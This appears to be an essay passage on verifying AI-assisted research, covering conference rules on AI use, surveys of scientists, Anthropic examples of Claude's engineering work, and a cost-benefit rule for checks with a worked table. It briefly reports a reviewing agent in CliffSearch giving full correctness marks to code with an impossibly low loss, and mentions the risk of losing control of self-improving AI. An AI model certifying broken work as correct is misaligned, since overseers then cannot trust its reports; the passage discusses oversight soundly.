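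The new rules limit each author to five submissions and make all submissions public, with the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use language models. Under STOC's call for papers, the human authors are responsible for the work and must disclose any substantive use of AI.

Each submission also needs a video of about 20 to 30 minutes in which a human author explains the main ideas and difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

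The committee calls these rules experiments and says that talks by authors who can't answer basic questions "might happen". The rules therefore show that experts take the risk seriously, but not how common it is.

A lab could set a similar test before adopting a new loss function by asking an engineer to explain what each term does and when it would fail. But a fluent explanation can be wrong, like the claim that AV-GRPO's gain came from a new formula, when that formula gives the same number as the old one. A reviewer could catch such a mistake by asking for an example worked out with both formulas.

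Researchers have less and less time for such questions. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. The scientists estimated their own time savings, and many worked in fields with physical experiments. Machine learning has the same problem when an agent can suggest a hundred loss functions in the time it takes to train one model.

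It is hard to tell how much people check these systems' work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that they asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests. They did so more often when the request required more expertise. They may have checked some of the remaining output outside ChatGPT.

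Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. One of its employees describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is only one person's remark, but it shows how someone can approve each step and still lose track of the work as a whole.

Requiring a full explanation of a design before using it would be too strict. People trained networks with gradient descent for decades before Cohen and colleagues explained why training often works when it should diverge under the textbook rule. It is more reasonable to require that someone can say what the design should do, what would count as failure, and how the team would notice it.

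### The case for delegating anyway

People make many of the same mistakes, such as letting test data leak, which has happened in hundreds of published papers. Anthropic studied the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of them before release. This doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised, but it suggests that people and agents miss different errors. If so, using both is safer than relying on either.

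Some results are also easy to check. When Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model while passing the same correctness tests. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. A person can time the faster program and rerun the tests, regardless of how the model produced it.

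Agents can also speed up checking. In AI4AI-Bench's weight-averaging task, the agent has to combine 72 image models into one. One agent packed the relevant weights into a single matrix in GPU memory, which cut the time to test a combination from about 190 seconds to 0.38. The agent used the faster test to compare five methods. Faster tests also make it easier to overfit a design to the proxy metric, so the final held-out test becomes more important.

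Refusing to delegate also has a downside. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so many of those errors would probably have remained without Claude.

### When is a check worth its cost?

Checking everything equally would waste time on harmless changes and leave too little for dangerous ones. A simple rule is to check a design when

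p × q × H > C

where p is the chance that the design contains an error, q is the chance that the check catches it, H is the harm avoided by catching it, and C is the cost of the check. With invented numbers, the rule gives different answers for a kernel, a hyperparameter and a loss function:

| Design | Check | p | q | H | p × q × H | C | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Varied shapes and inputs | 5% | 90% | $20,000 | $900 | $100 | Yes |
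| Learning rate for a small run | Three test runs | 20% | 70% | $500 | $70 | $300 | No |
| New loss for one model | Repeated seeds, an ablation and a larger model | 30% | 50% | $200,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 | No |
| The same loss for ten models | The same | 30% | 50% | $2,000,000 | $300,000 | $50,000 | Yes |

The kernel check is cheap and catches most errors, so it is worth running even if errors are rare. With a 1% chance of an error, it would still be worth $180. Once the kernel passes, the chance that it contains an error falls from 5% to about 0.5%, so a second $100 check that catches 90% of the remaining errors would be worth only about $94.

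A bad learning rate does little harm because it usually shows in the loss curve, and the team can stop the run and start again. But if a bad value would waste $100,000, the same test runs would be worth $14,000, and the team should do them.

The loss function is the most expensive to check, and whether the check is worthwhile depends on how many models will use the loss. Each model adds $30,000 to the value of the check, which covers its cost once at least two models use the loss. A team may be right to skip the check when it tries a loss on one model, but it should run the check before adopting that loss everywhere.

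A design that fails the rule can still be unsafe. For the single model, using the new loss function unchecked has an expected cost of 30% × $200,000, or $60,000. If the team expects to gain less than that from the new function, it should keep the old one or look for a better check.

The weakest number is often q, the share of errors the check catches, especially when a language model does the checking. The reviewing agent in CliffSearch gave full marks for correctness to code with an impossibly low loss. If the check on the new loss catches only 10% of errors instead of 50%, the check's value for ten models falls from $300,000 to $60,000, barely more than it costs.

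The value of p should be higher for the winner of a long search than for a design that someone proposed once, because the search may have picked the winner because an error raised its score. For a new kind of loss, there may be no record of past errors to estimate p from.

Anthropic warns that AI systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control of them. Multiplying the probability of that harm by its severity gives little guidance when both are guesses, so a lab needs to decide in advance which of an agent's changes require human approval.
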